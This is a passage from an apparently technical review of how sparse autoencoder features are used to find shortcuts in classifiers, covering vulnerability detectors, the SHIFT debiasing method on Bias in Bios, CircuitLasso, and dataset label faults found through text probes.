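Here uᵢ is the encoder's output for feature i before the threshold. Shan and colleagues worry that shrinkage from an ordinary sparsity penalty would erase an already weak signal. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.5 leaves a value of 2.0 unchanged and sets 0.4 to zero. The JumpReLU penalty applies to an approximate count of active features instead of their strengths.

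The more important change is that the SAE also learns from the labels. A linear classifier reads the features, and its error joins the loss:

L = reconstruction error + 0.5 × sparsity penalty + 1.0 × classification error

The classification error in SAGE's loss rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training data, whether the feature represents a coding style or a missing bounds check. The loss therefore can't distinguish vulnerability patterns from irrelevant ones, although Shan and colleagues expect it to favour vulnerability patterns. For the same reason, the 12.7-fold increase in signal-to-noise ratio they report for SAGE in one experiment doesn't show that it found vulnerability patterns. Training an SAE to separate the labels should raise the ratio whatever cue the SAE uses.

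The tests of SAGE used three collections. BigVul and PrimeVul contain C and C++ functions, and PreciseBugs contains files in 13 languages. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. All rows except the last use Llama-3.1-8B as the language model.

| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.265 | 0.119 | −0.009 |
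| Linear classifier on the activations | 0.418 | 0.162 | −0.017 |
| SAE trained without labels | 0.598 | 0.180 | 0.070 |
| SAGE | 0.751 | 0.216 | 0.118 |
| Best competing method with any model | 0.666 | 0.151 | 0.028 |

The best competitor was different on each dataset. On PreciseBugs it was Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from November 2025, and the 318% improvement the paper highlights is an increase from 0.028 to 0.118. On PrimeVul, SAGE found about 180 of 550 vulnerable functions and raised about 810 false alarms.

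The PreciseBugs column needs particular caution because the methods don't seem to have had the same test set. A method that flags every sample has a precision equal to the share of vulnerable samples. One variant in the paper flagged everything and had a precision of 16.8%, while a competing method that flagged practically everything had 19.5%, and SAGE's own scores imply a share of 20.9%. With correlations this close to zero, the difference in test sets could matter. Shan and colleagues also cut long files down to a window centred on the known location of the bug or fix, which someone scanning a new program wouldn't know.

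To limit memorisation, Shan and colleagues removed training functions that closely resembled test functions in BigVul and PrimeVul, and for PreciseBugs they tested only on samples from after January 2023. But they don't report keeping the training and test projects separate. They also trained a new SAE for each dataset and language model, so they never tested one set of features on a second dataset. The "unseen distributions" in the paper are later samples from the same collection. The researchers say they don't claim to eliminate shortcut learning.

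They also don't say what any feature represents. They found that about 220 features, less than 1% of the total, are enough for 95% of SAGE's best performance. They take this as a sign that SAGE isn't memorising the data, but it is equally compatible with SAGE using a small number of shortcuts. Interpreting the features would be harder than in Marmello's work because SAGE uses only the activation of the last token, which in these models can collect information from all the tokens before it. Each feature therefore has a list of functions instead of a list of top tokens. An analyst would have to compare whole functions or delete parts of them to see what the feature responds to.

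### What vulnerability benchmarks reward

Two studies by overlapping teams give reason to doubt high scores on this kind of data. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that in 88% of them the task was to decide whether a single function, seen in isolation, is vulnerable. They then drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of the researchers independently examined all 300 functions, which took more than 150 hours.

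Only 151 of the 300 functions were actually vulnerable. The datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed it, but a patch often changes other functions as well, for instance to pass along a new argument. For all 151, the function's code alone wasn't enough to tell that it was vulnerable. One function, for example, divides by a number it receives from its caller and crashes if that number is zero, which is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass a zero. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the researchers could invent a context in which the function would be vulnerable.

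This also affects the null checks in the Java pairs. A function without such a check is faulty only if some caller can pass it a null. A detector that treats a missing check as a bug will raise false alarms in any project that checks for nulls in the callers instead.

To test how well a detector can do with superficial cues alone, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, which ignore word order. Training took 30 minutes on a laptop. On BigVul, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.86, against 0.96 for the best published method. On Devign, its accuracy was 63%, against the best method's 68%. Its F1 of 0.62 there is uninformative, since always answering "vulnerable" would give about 0.65. On DiverseVul it failed, with an F1 of 0.11 against 0.48.

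The researchers point out that this doesn't prove that the published detectors use such cues. Some useful words are also legitimate evidence. A call to a function that copies memory without checking its length is a sensible reason for suspicion, even if only the context can show whether the code is vulnerable. A detector can therefore do better than chance from a single function without using any shortcut.

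But the wrong labels make it hard to defend the highest scores in this way. In the BigVul sample, only 39 of the 100 functions labelled vulnerable actually were. If that share holds for the whole dataset, a detector that flagged exactly the real vulnerabilities would have a recall of 39% and an F1 of at most 0.56. Even if the true share were 50%, the limit would be 0.67. A detector that scores 0.86 or 0.96 must be good at predicting which functions a security patch touched, whether or not they were vulnerable. SAGE's best F1 on BigVul is 0.80. Shan and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the dataset but don't report correcting its labels, so the same objection probably applies to their features. They attribute the much lower scores on PrimeVul and PreciseBugs to gaps in what the language model knows, but weaker superficial cues in those datasets could also explain them.

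The evidence is more direct for an older detector, VulDeePecker. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 39,757 code snippets from VulDeePecker's dataset and found that certain buffer sizes occurred in only one of the two classes. The detector used such artifacts, and a linear classifier based on counts of short token sequences did better on the same data.

An earlier paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023), tested what detectors rely on by editing the code. Risse and Böhme edited the test data of six detectors, all fine-tuned transformers, in 11 ways that shouldn't affect whether a function is vulnerable. Renaming variables made little difference. Adding a second function and a call to it lowered accuracy on Devign by 1.8 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the detector, and reordering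 the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points. Training on edited code restored most of the lost accuracy if the test used the same kind of edit, but not if it used a different one.

They also built a dataset of 26,200 functions that pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version. The six detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary Devign test data but only 43.4% on the pairs. A detector that gave both versions the same label would score 50%, so these detectors called the patched version vulnerable more often than the original. This may be because patches tend to add code and the detectors had learned to associate longer or more complicated functions with vulnerabilities.

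When Risse and Böhme trained the detectors on such pairs, the detectors' average accuracy rose to 59.8%. This is the closest comparison for the Java study, which also trained and tested on pairs. One of the six detectors was GraphCodeBERT, which Melo and colleagues used as a baseline. The detectors did only somewhat better than chance with around 20,000 training functions, while the forest on Gemma 2B's features reached an F1 of 0.89 with about 144. Java bugs may be easier to recognise than vulnerabilities in C, and SAE features may be better inputs when data are scarce. But a small test set and a cue such as added null checks could produce the same result, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish these explanations.

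Simple controls would narrow down the possible explanations. Melo and colleagues could train the same forest on only the numbers of tokens, conditions and null checks in each function. If it scored close to 0.89, the SAE features would have contributed little. Shan and colleagues could run the word-count classifier on their filtered version of BigVul, where it may do worse because near-duplicates have been removed.

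SAE features could also help explain the results of the editing tests. When a harmless edit changes a detector's prediction, the test shows that the detector relies on something irrelevant but doesn't identify it. If the detector is built on SAE features, an analyst can list the features that changed with the edit, restore them to their earlier values one at a time, and see which one brings back the old prediction. The analyst could then look for the cue in the functions that activate that feature most strongly.

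## A classifier of biographies with a planted gender cue

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew in advance which shortcuts the classifier had learned, so nobody could check whether an SAE had revealed them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) planted a shortcut by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then looked for the SAE features behind its predictions and switched off those related to gender. This is a more direct test of whether a classifier relies on SAE features than Marmello's, which only deleted tokens from the input.

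### Professors, nurses and two accuracies

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that gives each person's profession and gender. In the training set, gender and profession each predict the label perfectly, so a classifier can fit the data using either one. Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only gender would classify half of these biographies correctly.

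One can score the same predictions twice, once for profession and once for gender, by counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". For a male professor or a female nurse, the two scores always agree. For a female professor or a male nurse, exactly one of them is right. The average of the two accuracies therefore can't exceed 75%, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. The two accuracies also determine how often the classifier gets the profession right when gender points the other way:

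accuracy on conflicting biographies = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

The classifier builds on Pythia-70M, a general language model with six layers. Marks and colleagues left the language model unchanged, averaged the activations of all tokens at its fifth layer, and trained a linear classifier on the result. They couldn't get above chance with the sixth layer and couldn't determine why. Because every token enters the average, a feature can affect the prediction whichever token it fires on. This avoids the problem with Marmello's last-layer features, which fired on tokens that the classification layer never used.

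The trained classifier had a profession accuracy of 61.9% and a gender accuracy of 87.4%. By the formula above, it got the profession right for only 24.5% of the conflicting biographies and followed gender for the rest. Both conditions for a shortcut therefore hold, at least on this balanced set.

### Switching off a feature

The method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), needs SAEs for the language model. Marks and colleagues trained them on the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and on several outputs within each layer. Sixteen of these SAEs sit at or before the point where the classifier reads its input. Each has 64 features for every one of the model's 512 dimensions, which gives 524,288 features across the sixteen.

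An activation x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error ε(x):

x = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + ε(x)

In these SAEs, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. To ablate feature i, one subtracts only its own contribution, which is its strength fᵢ(x) times its decoder direction dᵢ:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The SAE's error, ε(x), stays in place because removing it would also change the prediction. Suppose the classifier's score for "nurse" is 2.0, of which a gender feature contributes 1.5, a nursing feature 0.8 and the error −0.3. Subtracting the gender feature leaves a score of 0.5. Passing on the SAE's reconstruction without that feature would instead give 0.8, which mixes the effect of removing gender with the effect of removing the error. In a separate test on grammar, removing the errors from the main activations severely disrupted Pythia-70M.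 The drawback of keeping the error is that any gender information in ε(x) remains, however many features one ablates.

### Estimating each feature's effect

To decide which features to examine, Marks and colleagues estimated how much each one affects the classifier's loss m, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label y:

IEᵢ = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y | x)

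IE stands for indirect effect, which is indirect because the feature acts on the output through the rest of the network. A positive value means the loss rises without the feature, so the classifier was using it to get the label right. On the training set, gender features have positive effects, as profession features do.

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each feature and each biography. A cheaper estimate, called attribution patching, multiplies the feature's strength by the slope of the loss:

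IEᵢ ≈ −fᵢ(x) · ∂m/∂fᵢ

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this slope for all the features. But the estimate can be far off when the classifier is confident. Suppose the score for "nurse" is 6, with 5 coming from one gender feature and 1 from everything else. The probability of "nurse" is then 0.998, and the loss is nearly flat. Removing the gender feature lowers the probability to 0.73 and raises the loss by 0.31, while the estimated increase is only 0.012.

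Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over N = 10 strengths between zero and the actual one, a method called integrated gradients:

IEᵢ ≈ −fᵢ(x) · (1/N) Σ ∂m/∂fᵢ at strength α·fᵢ(x), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

In the example this gives 0.38, which is much closer to the true value. (The 2024 preprint omits the factor 1/N, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) include in the conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Omitting it would multiply every score by ten without changing the ranking.)

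Both estimates consider one feature at a time, so they can miss features that duplicate each other. If two gender features each contributed 5 to the score, removing either one would leave a score of 6 and hardly change the loss, but removing both would change it a lot. A typical biography indicates gender many times, through pronouns, titles and first names, so some duplication is likely.

The researchers summed each feature's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the sums across biographies, and kept only the 67 features whose average exceeded 0.1 in absolute value. Selecting features by their effect on the label is the main advantage over Marmello's rankings, which didn't use it.

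### Judging the features and retraining

For each of the 67 features, Marks and colleagues looked at the texts from a general collection that activated it most, and at the words whose predicted probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged one feature irrelevant to profession because it activates on words related to women in women's biographies and makes the language model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". They kept another that activates on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and ablated them.

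As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same training set with the 55 features still off. Gender predicts the labels in that set as well as before, but the activations now carry less information about gender, so the classifier has to rely more on profession. Retraining could also do harm by giving more weight to any gender features the judges had missed.

The table gives the results on the balanced set. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest profession accuracy. The last column is calculated from the first two using the formula given earlier.

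| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Conflicting biographies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Twenty keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
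| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as the classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Ablation produced most of the improvement. The features the judges chose worked at least as well as 55 features chosen by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, a method that requires gender labels.

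The researchers gave up on a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Machine-learning researchers who rated the 30 most influential units of each kind gave the features an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the neurons 36.0. The neuron result in the table therefore relied on the gender labels, and it was still much worse. This shows that 55 features isolate gender better than 55 neurons do, but not how many neurons would be enough, since gender may be spread over many of them.

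Marks and colleagues call the keyword classifier concept bottleneck probing. They chose 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activation was to each word's activation. A linear classifier then used only those 20 similarities. This limits the classifier to approved evidence, but it doesn't show which shortcut the classifier would otherwise have taken.

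### Ten features for single words

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to show the value of SAEs. Ten of the 55 features belong to the SAE on the embeddings. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

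A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so a feature of the embeddings can't depend on context. It can only group tokens, such as "she" and "her". To remove most of the shortcut, the SAEs therefore only had to group tokens, not find any other relations between them.

The post also describes repairing the classifier without SAEs, by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then training on the biased set. On layer 1, this gave a profession accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, which matches SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%. The method also requires knowing which words to delete.

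Finding these words would not have been hard either. In the training set, "he" and "she" separate the two labels almost perfectly, so they should rank near the top of any list that orders words by their association with the label. An analyst could make this list in seconds, as Wang and colleagues did with the input fields of network packets. The list would also contain words like "patient" and "university", so someone would still have to pick out the gender words, just as someone had to sort the 67 features.

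The post concludes only that a dataset like this can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. A better test would need a cue that no list of words captures, such as a self-praising tone that happened to correlate with one profession.

### Scoring SAEs with a known cue

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing SAEs, which they call spurious correlation removal. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

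S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended label, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. With the profession accuracies from Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge in two ways. In the first, they ranked features by their effect on the biased classifier. They then gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each feature's top texts and predicted words and had it judge whether the feature related to gender or to a profession. The model's judgments agreed only moderately with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

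The second way does without a judge. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, to predict gender itself, and scored each feature by

I = (dᵢ · P)(mean fᵢ for women − mean fᵢ for men)

Here P is the vector of the probe's weights. The first factor is how much the feature moves the probe's output per unit of strength, and the second is the difference between the feature's average strength for women and for men. If dᵢ · P is 0.5 and the feature averages 0.8 for women and 0.1 for men, its score is 0.35. A feature with the same average for both groups has a score of zero, however strong it is. The researchers ablated the features with the largest absolute scores.

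The probe version is fast enough to run repeatedly during SAE training. On Gemma-2-2B, its scores correlated well with those of the judge version (r = 0.81), and the judge rated most of the selected features as interpretable. In the judge version, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did better than standard SAEs on this model, and they did best with 20 to 100 active features per token. Better SAEs can also simplify the method. On Pythia-70M, a single TopK SAE at the layer the classifier reads gave 90% profession accuracy, compared with 88% for standard SAEs at all the locations Marks and colleagues had used.

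But the probe removes the part of SHIFT that matters for discovering shortcuts, because training it requires knowing that gender is the cue and having gender labels for the biographies. The score then measures how cleanly an SAE separates gender from profession. An SAE could score well even if nobody could tell from the top tokens that its features were related to gender.

A related test in the same paper measures whether ablating one class's features affects only that class. Without the language model as judge, an untrained SAE with random weights did relatively well on this test, even though reading its features would reveal nothing about a classifier. The researchers suggest it did well because about 9,000 of its features were active per token.

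Karvonen and colleagues also found that a classifier won't necessarily rely on a planted cue, even one that perfectly predicts the training labels. Classifiers trained on Gemma-2-2B's activations mostly used profession instead of gender. For professors and nurses, profession accuracy was 86% and gender accuracy 64%, so when gender and profession pointed to different labels, these classifiers got the profession right about 72% of the time. The balance depended on training settings, and with large batches gender accuracy fell below 55%. To get a useful score on this model, the researchers reversed the task and ablated profession to improve the prediction of gender.

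### CircuitLasso and larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for the relevant features without estimating any effects. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages each feature over the tokens of a biography and fits a linear classifier to the averages z:

minimize L_pred(y, Aᵀz) + λ Σ |Aᵢ|

The penalty pushes most of the coefficients Aᵢ towards zero. The researchers read the features with the largest coefficients, set the gender-related ones to zero and passed the remaining values to the classifier, with or without retraining it.

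SHIFT starts from a classifier trained on ordinary activations and looks for the features it uses. CircuitLasso instead trains a new classifier on the features, as Melo and colleagues did for Java bugs. The new classifier never receives the reconstruction error, so it can't use any information about gender that the error contains. Its coefficients show which features predict the label, but an existing classifier of the same biographies may rely on different ones.

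On Pythia-70M, profession accuracy was 90.5% before retraining and 94.2% after, close to SHIFT's results. Yin and colleagues also tested two larger models, the second with about nine billion parameters.

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
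| Twenty keywords | 90.1% | 50.2% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 50.2% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

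Without retraining, both methods work much worse here than on Pythia-70M. A classifier that guesses at random has a gender accuracy of 50%, so the gender accuracies near 50% don't by themselves show success. Adding the profession and gender accuracies and subtracting 50% gives the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, for whom gender and profession agree. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT lowered this accuracy from 99% to 74%. Ablation had removed the classifier's reliance on gender but also made it worse at classifying professions, and retraining repaired the damage.

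On the larger model, the keyword classifier does nearly as well as the best SAE methods and matches the highest worst-group accuracy. Anyone who only wants a fair classifier of professors and nurses could therefore do without SAEs. SAEs may still have an advantage in revealing cues that nobody had named.

The original classifier on Gemma-2-2B got the profession right for 40% of the conflicting biographies, compared with about 72% for the classifiers Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same model. The two groups may have used different layers or training settings. We can learn little about one classifier from an audit of another, even when both use the same language model and the same kind of biased data.

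Yin and colleagues present speed as their main result. CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds to select features on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4. These times exclude the manual work of reading the selected features. CircuitLasso selected 41 features on Pythia-70M, which would take about two hours to read at three minutes each, so saving less than four minutes of computation makes little difference. The saving would matter more for larger models or for an analyst with many classifiers to check.

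CircuitLasso can also link features in one layer to features in the next. Yin and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 Small on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A layer 12 feature fires on words ending in "-self", and replacing "himself" with "him" in one sentence stopped it from firing. CircuitLasso linked this feature to a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst. The researchers call the link spurious and suggest that the two often occur in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry."

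Such a link could be a useful sign of a fault in a dataset, but it doesn't show that the language model itself connects the two ideas. The method averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so two features that fire on different words of the same sentences will correlate even if neither affects the other. The grammar classifier was also weak, with 95.7% accuracy on its training sentences but only 72.8% on the test sentences, where a version with its coefficients shrunk almost to zero still reached 69.1%. Many of its large coefficients may therefore reflect memorized sentences.

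### A judge who knows what to look for

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove an unintended cue without knowing in advance what it is. They used no gender labels, but they had built the training set around gender and judged the features themselves. A judge who expects gender will recognise it in a feature for "husband" and "née". The experiment doesn't measure how often a judge without this knowledge would pick the same 55 features.

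Gender is also an easy cue to judge, because most people agree that a classifier shouldn't use it to predict whether someone is a professor or a nurse. A feature for "filename" in a web request would be harder to judge, because its top tokens wouldn't show whether the word is a sensible sign of an attack or an accident of the training data.

Whether gender is relevant can also depend on the purpose. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) wanted Gemma-2-9B to stop associating professions with gender and race but still recognise the demographics that names suggest. Ablating features chosen by their effect on the output reduced these stereotypes without harming that ability. Choosing features by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. So there may be no single best way to choose features, even within one model and one kind of bias.

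A blind version of the experiment would test discovery more directly. One team could train several classifiers on biographies, some with a different planted cue each, such as the length of the text, the country of the university or the use of the first person, and some with none. A second team would receive only the classifiers, the SAEs and the biased training data, and would have to name any planted cue in each classifier. A third team could try the same with LIME or a ranked list of words. Counting correct answers and false alarms would show whether SAE features help people find a shortcut they don't already suspect.

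## Dataset faults found through text classifiers

Researchers have also applied SAEs to datasets in which nobody had planted a cue. Some features led them to unexpected faults, such as wrong labels or a punctuation mark that revealed the label. In most of these cases, a simpler tool found the same fault or easily could have.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as recognising spam or front-page headlines, for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a general language model they left unchanged. Each probe received only the activation of a text's last token, either directly or as the SAE features that fired on it. For the SAE probes, they kept the k features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this ranking, whereas they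 added up in the Java bug study.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

CoLA is a widely used collection of English sentences, each labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature 369585, in an SAE with about a million features, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Used alone as a classifier, it had an AUC of 0.76. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

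The researchers read the sentences that were labelled grammatical but on which the feature fired, and many seemed ungrammatical. For instance, CoLA labels "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. To estimate how common such errors are, they had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote as the correct answer. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong.

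They then compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: logistic regression on the activation, a dense SAE probe with 128 features, and feature 369585 alone. On held-out sentences, all three agreed with the vote about as often as the original labels did. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did best, followed by the dense SAE probe, with logistic regression well behind.

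The single feature's lead is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier is correct on a mislabelled sentence whenever it contradicts the label, so a coin toss would be correct half the time. Since the classifiers had similar overall accuracy, the one that did better on the mislabelled sentences must have done worse on the others. Suppose each agrees with the vote on 75% of all sentences. If the single feature is correct on 60% of the mislabelled quarter, it is correct on 80% of the rest. If logistic regression is correct on 30% of the mislabelled quarter, it is correct on 90% of the rest.

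The number of adjustable weights probably explains the difference. Training a classifier on one feature does little more than set a threshold, so it can't learn the dataset's errors, whereas logistic regression can fit thousands of weights to them. A single feature may therefore be useful for checking labels even if it doesn't classify grammar more accurately.

The 25% is probably too high. Of the sentences labelled grammatical, the five on which the feature fired most strongly include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." This word order is literary but correct, yet the language models voted it ungrammatical. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of CoLA's labels. The feature and the votes both come from language models, so both may treat rare constructions as ungrammatical.

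Logistic regression also exposed the fault. The sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently rejected include "In front of them happen" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep". Its top five arguably contain more real errors than the feature's top five. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the problem through the SAE and only later found that logistic regression would have revealed it too.

### Full stops and text lengths

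The other fault that Kantamneni and colleagues examined closely was in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. Feature 105150 separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. A language model had described the feature as marking statistical or numerical data, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers therefore looked at how the texts ended and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This difference matters a great deal for a probe that receives only the last token.

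Logistic regression also led to the same conclusion. When the researchers ran their baseline probe on more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Counting the final characters in each class would have been even quicker, but only if someone had thought to check them.

The researchers list a more puzzling case without explaining it. Feature 106376 had AUCs of about 0.99 on three tasks made from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Its description mentions mathematical notation, but the researchers concluded that it responds to the length of the text. If each task set one topic against all the others, length alone couldn't separate all three, because one of the three topics would have texts of intermediate length. The difference in length therefore probably arose when someone assembled the examples for each task, rather than in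 AG News itself. Comparing the average lengths of the two classes would have revealed it.

In both cases, the automatic description of the feature was misleading. A language model also misdescribed a feature that recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, saying that it marked the names of researchers and scientific authors. An analyst who searched the descriptions for suspicious cues would have missed the full stops and the text lengths.

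### SAE probes against simple baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on all 113 tasks by imagining a practitioner who tries several and keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data. The practitioner first chooses among five baselines, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and then chooses again with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test AUC would have been slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

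The researchers had expected SAE probes to help when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, but they found no average gain. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One of these tasks was to recognise sentences containing "living room". Feature 122774 did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

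They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, rank the eight features of this probe by relevance, much as the judges in SHIFT sorted features by hand. It ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, which seems sensible, but that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65. The researchers suggest that either the feature's description was poor or the test set contained a spurious cue of its own.

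Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, using the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text. With this change, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline was still limited to the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues gave it access to the whole text as well, with a probe of the form

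score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation of token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe looks for. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. (The paper says this comparison covered 60 datasets, but the three percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.)

These results concern accuracy, and a slightly less accurate probe could still be better for finding faults. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that logistic regression gives only one combined direction, while an SAE probe splits the decision into several features that an analyst can read separately. But one direction was enough to find the two faults they studied closely.

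### SAEfarer and the confusion matrix

An analyst using SAE features in this way needs to know which of the thousands to read. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present a tool for this, SAEfarer, in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main example is a BERT classifier that sorts AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained a TopK SAE with 6,144 features, up to eight of which can fire on each token, on the classifier's activations.

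SAEfarer makes a confusion matrix for every feature, a table that counts articles by true label and predicted label. It includes only articles with at least one token that activates the feature. The user picks a combination of labels, such as Sci/Tech articles classified as Business, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their articles with that combination. If a feature fires in 200 articles and 30 of them are Sci/Tech articles classified as Business, its score is 15%. The user can also rank features by all errors or by all predictions of one label.

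These rankings are clearly better than Marmello's averages for finding errors, because they use both the labels and the predictions. But rare features can get high scores by chance. If the classifier gets 5% of articles wrong, we would expect two or three of every 1,000 features that fire in only two articles to have an error rate of 100%. SAEfarer displays how often each feature fires, so a careful user can discount such cases. The rankings also ignore activation strength. One feature fires strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle and weakly on an article that uses "shuttled" as a verb, but that article counts as much as one about the Shuttle.

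Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five doctoral students who work on interpretability. After some practice, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the AG News classifier. The students found the confusion-matrix rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some found features with high error rates where it seemed reasonable to confuse the classes. But the tool showed only a few words around the token that activated the feature most strongly, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. They would have needed the whole article to find faults like those in CoLA.

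The short excerpts also made features hard to verify. When a student copied an excerpt into the tool's test box, the feature might not fire the same way, because its activation can depend on words outside the excerpt. Some students doubted the quality of the SAEs because they couldn't interpret some of the features.

Most of the students wanted to see all the features that fire on a given text, which SAEfarer didn't show. One wanted to explore features that often fire together, and another wanted to find groups of such features that occur with particular predictions or errors. The tool treats every feature separately, so it can't show that two cues lead to an error only in combination.

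The study collected opinions on the tool but didn't count how many faults the students found with it or with a simpler method. An obvious comparison would be to rank words in the same way, by the share of articles containing each word that were misclassified. Kerrigan and colleagues also acknowledge that their rankings show only that features correlate with the predictions, not that they affect them.

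### Features that fire together

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built an analysis much like the one the students asked for, but to study datasets rather than classifiers. They run each text through a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of its SAE features fire. They then look for pairs of features i and j that occur in the same texts more often than chance would predict, measured by normalized pointwise mutual information:

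NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

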